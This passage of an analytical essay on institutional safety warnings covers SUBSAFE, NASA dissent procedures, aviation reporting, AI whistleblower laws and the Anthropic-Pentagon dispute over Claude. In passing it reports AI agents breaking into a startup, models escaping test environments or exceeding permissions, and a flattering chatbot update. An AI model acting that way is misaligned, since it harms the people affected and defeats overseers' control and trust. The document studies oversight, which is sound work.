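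Whether Claude is reliable enough for use in an autonomous weapon has to be judged again for every new model. The clause Anthropic wanted would have required the Pentagon to get the company's agreement before using a later Claude in such a weapon. Without it, the Pentagon could go ahead as soon as its own testers were satisfied or its commanders were unwilling to wait any longer.

Parnell's assurance also leaves a lot open, since "human involvement" can mean very little. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because attention and skill fade. The Pentagon might sincerely agree that Claude should not choose targets alone and still overestimate how much a tired operator adds to safety. If the trough exists here, it is more likely to be in such assumptions about supervision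 than in anything Hegseth said about Claude.

By March the Pentagon was expressing more doubt about Claude than Anthropic, its maker, was. Michael's memo described a "black box" that might contain hidden biases and could degrade over time, although Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change on its own. Eight months earlier the Pentagon had signed its agreement with the company, and the customers' feedback had been good. The technology had not become much worse in between, but the relationship had broken down. On MacKenzie's graph, the Pentagon had moved from the committed users to the alienated outsiders, who doubt most. This fits his idea that confidence follows people's ties to a programme, but the memo may not record what anyone really believed, because officials wrote it to justify a penalty and Michael was still trying to close the deal two days later.

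Lahsen's difficulty in telling producers from users also arises here. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, but it can't see what the military does with the model. The Pentagon runs its own evaluations, which Anthropic doesn't supervise. Each side lacked information it needed to judge whether Claude was fit for a particular weapon, and they had little reason to share it while fighting over contract terms.

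Unlike Applegate's and Dunn's warnings, Anthropic's reached the Secretary himself. The Pentagon overruled the restriction based on it. But the public record doesn't show that the military went on to use Claude in an autonomous weapon, so we can't conclude that it ignored the warning itself. A buyer can reject a supplier's veto and still take its advice, at least while the two still work together.

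The designation probably harmed later warnings more than this one. Hegseth counted it in other suppliers' favour that they had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Some of these companies may have had no doubts about their models, and others may have kept their doubts to themselves. Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks.

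These are predictions by people who sided with Anthropic. Still, a company that now doubts whether its model can tell a fighter jet from an airliner has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to understate that doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could have avoided this by buying elsewhere. Losing one contract is an ordinary risk of disagreeing with a customer, and a supplier can plan for it.

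## Rules that give engineers a say, and evidence of their effect

Engineers who speak up can lose their jobs. Some rules protect engineers who object, and others require managers to consult them or respond to their objections. Most of these rules followed a disaster, which makes their effect hard to measure. Organisations usually change many things at once after an accident, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nothing changes.

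### Requiring managers to ask

After the loss of Columbia, the Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. Its engineers would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to grant any waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before the loss of Challenger, the same person, Lawrence Mulloy, had managed the boosters and waived the launch constraint on them.

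One of the Board's models was SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. A SUBSAFE project manager controls the money and the schedule, but can choose only among designs that a separate group of engineers has approved. For parts that keep seawater out, the shipyard must retain evidence of what they are made of and how they were tested.

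The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968. Kroll and colleagues count the Scorpion as covered by SUBSAFE, and note that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. The Navy told Congress in 2003 that the Scorpion was never certified under the programme, and the cause of the sinking is still disputed. By the Navy's count, it has gone more than 60 years without losing a certified submarine. At the old rate, it would have lost about 20 submarines in that time. The drop is much too large to be luck, though SUBSAFE isn't the only cause, because submarines also improved in other ways.

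The evidence for NASA's version is less convincing. The agency created the authority, then moved it into the engineering departments of its field centres in 2006. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had lost two crews in its first 113 missions, and at that rate there was about a two in three chance of the same result without any reform.

Congress tried something similar for aircraft in December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each company employee who certifies planes on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with these employees face fines. The Act also ordered a panel of experts to examine the safety culture of companies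 with such employees.

The panel published its findings on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had reorganised the certifying employees so that managers had fewer chances to pressure them, which the panel considered an improvement. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. Many employees were also unsure which of several reporting systems to use. There are no comparable interviews from before the Act, so the findings show which problems remained in 2023 but not how much difference the Act had made.

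On 5 January 2024, while the review panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts had been missing since the plane left the factory. Workers had opened the plug to allow a repair, and Boeing could find no record of that work. Stronger rights for certifying engineers would have done little to prevent the accident, because they had no record to question.

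### Getting a warning to people who need it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Someone who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the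 protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

People have filed more than two million reports, so the promise of confidentiality evidently encourages reporting. It is much harder to tell how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but after the Dulles crash the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and either change might have prevented later crashes.

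Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators reviewed earlier records, including voluntary reports, and counted 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they had come much closer. The FAA had the data but had not changed the helicopter route.

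Whistleblower laws address the harder case of an employer who wants to keep a warning inside the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous channel to company boards, regulators and outside experts, and for protection if they went public after other channels had failed. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.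 OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly answered the letter. Congress has been considering a broader law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
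| Which dangers | Specific and substantial ones, from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific ones to public safety, public health or national security |
| Which violations | Breaches of SB 53 itself | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |

SB 53's threshold would exclude many useful warnings. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the July break-in would have had trouble showing that the problem could kill 50 people. Dunn's analysis of Davis-Besse might have met the threshold, but a Boeing engineer's concern about one badly fitted part might not. The threshold also reduces the number of false alarms that reach the state.

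Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but object to its condition that the company must have failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. They argue that an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and that courts would need years to settle what the phrase means. The condition gives a company the chance to fix a problem before an employee takes it to the government, but the employee has to decide whether to speak without knowing whether a judge will find the company's response appropriate.

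The bill also leaves out people who test a company's models while working for somebody else, such as researchers at an independent evaluator. Narrow definitions weakened an earlier whistleblower law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, two of the law's sponsors complained that narrow readings of it had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

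Even a covered employee may struggle to prove that a warning led to their dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show only that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal. Employees who won could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

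Employers have a legitimate worry about leaks, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker or a competitor. The bill limits this risk by protecting reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but not to the public. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover public disclosure too when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. That would have helped the people who wrote the 2024 letter, but it would leave each employee to judge which secrets are safe to publish. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell a necessary warning from a breach of trust, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers.

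The federal whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June its sponsors had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but a 50–46 vote failed to bring the defence bill to the Senate floor, according to POGO, a watchdog group. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September. Congress had not yet negotiated a final defence bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

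Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could replace part of SB 53. It would put safety rules for the most capable models under federal law, and it comes from a package that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

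### Stating limits that people can use

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help to run a power grid. The developer must supply instructions that state what the system is for, how accurate it is, and which foreseeable conditions could make it dangerous. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. If the organisation has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the developer and stop using the system.

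A rule like this would have addressed both parts of the failure at Dhahran. The office in Huntsville would have had to say how long a Patriot's computer could run, and a commander who kept it on longer would have known he was breaking an instruction. But the Act exempts military systems. Flattering people also doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk, so Article 13 would not have required OpenAI to warn users about its April 2025 update.

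The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. On that timetable, there can be no before-and-after evidence of their effect for years.

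Kroll and colleagues doubt that written limits have much effect by themselves. Researchers have proposed many formats for documenting AI models and data, but very few have tested whether the documents make anything safer. Kroll and colleagues would prefer *traceability*, meaning that investigators can follow a system's design and behaviour back to the decisions behind them. Programmers' tools record every change to the code, but the reasons for changing a requirement usually end up in scattered notes or go unrecorded. Better records of these reasons might have helped the developers of Ariane 5.

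Kroll and colleagues define traceability in terms of decisions. They want organisations to say clearly who is accountable for decisions, but don't ask for a named person behind each requirement. Naming one would tell engineers whom to warn, which nobody at Babcock & Wilcox knew. It would also give managers someone to blame after an accident, which could discourage people from recording their doubts.

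Companies can also write too many warnings. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (2011), Duke, Friedlin and Ryan counted an average of about 70 side effects on each American drug label. Manufacturers have little to lose by listing another one, and doctors have to guess which ones matter. An AI developer who fears a lawsuit could likewise list 70 limits, and an important one like "restart every 20 hours" would be easy to miss. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and that organisations often shift responsibility onto operators in this way, as with the sticker for the baggage handler at Orly.

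Surgical checklists may show how a useful procedure can turn into paperwork. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in different countries. Before cutting, the surgical team had to confirm the patient's identity and say what might go wrong. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients. Ontario then made its hospitals use such checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that chance could explain, although the hospitals reported using the checklist for nearly every operation. Perhaps many teams were only ticking the boxes, or the first study may have overstated the benefit, since it had no comparison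 group.

### Requiring an answer

When a manager disagrees with an engineer's warning, the engineer can ask for the disagreement in writing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a formal procedure for this since 1980. An employee submits a "differing professional opinion", a panel reviews it, and a senior official must give a written decision, which the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the reactors should be shut down until the owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his argument and then his appeal. The plant has since run without an earthquake accident, but big earthquakes are too rare for this to show who was right.

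NASA adopted a similar right of appeal after the Columbia accident. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its chief of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. They recorded their objection but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch, and Discovery returned safely.

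Griffin may have been right or lucky, but he knew exactly who objected and why, which Aldrich did not in 1986. The objectors also had a chance to consider what would happen if the foam did come off. These are the main benefits of written dissent. But it can also produce defensive warnings, because an engineer who signs an objection avoids blame if things go wrong and loses little if they don't. A manager who receives many such warnings will reasonably start to skim them.

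SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the company's response, and brief directors at least once a quarter. The company can still reject a concern. The law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge its effect on decisions.

Appointing an official critic is a weaker remedy. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little influence when the group knew the dissent was only a role. They think a critic needs independence, information, protection and some real power over the decision. Managers under pressure may still reopen the argument each time, so Kroll and colleagues want organisations to agree in advance which concerns will be decisive.

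The best example of such a rule comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. A company that promises a service will work 99.9 percent of the time allows it about 43 minutes of failure a month, called its *error budget*. Once failures have used up the budget, the company stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can override the rule, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. Engineers no longer need to win an argument about whether a particular launch feels risky, because everyone agreed on the limit when no launch was at stake.

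Error budgets work for websites partly because small failures are frequent and do little harm, so engineers can count them. They are unsuitable for failures as serious as reactor meltdowns. An AI company could perhaps use one to limit how often a model exceeds its permissions in tests, as long as those tests can't do serious harm.

OpenAI moved some way towards fixed conditions in 2026. In August it announced that it was rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that teams whose training runs fell short of the new requirements would have to stop for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: isolating models during research, testing and closely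 monitoring them when staff use them internally, and guarding against misuse once customers have them. The first two stages come before release, which is when the July break-in happened. In early December it was still too soon to tell whether the document had changed a decision.

The company had by then accepted some delay. It had withheld GPT-6.1, which Saachi Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar", and paused the training of its most advanced models, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). How much a company loses by pausing depends on what its competitors do in the meantime.

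OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Confidence is a much looser condition than a fixed limit of 43 minutes. The executives who judge whether they are confident enough also lose the most from waiting. NASA's managers were confident before the fatal Challenger launch in January 1986.
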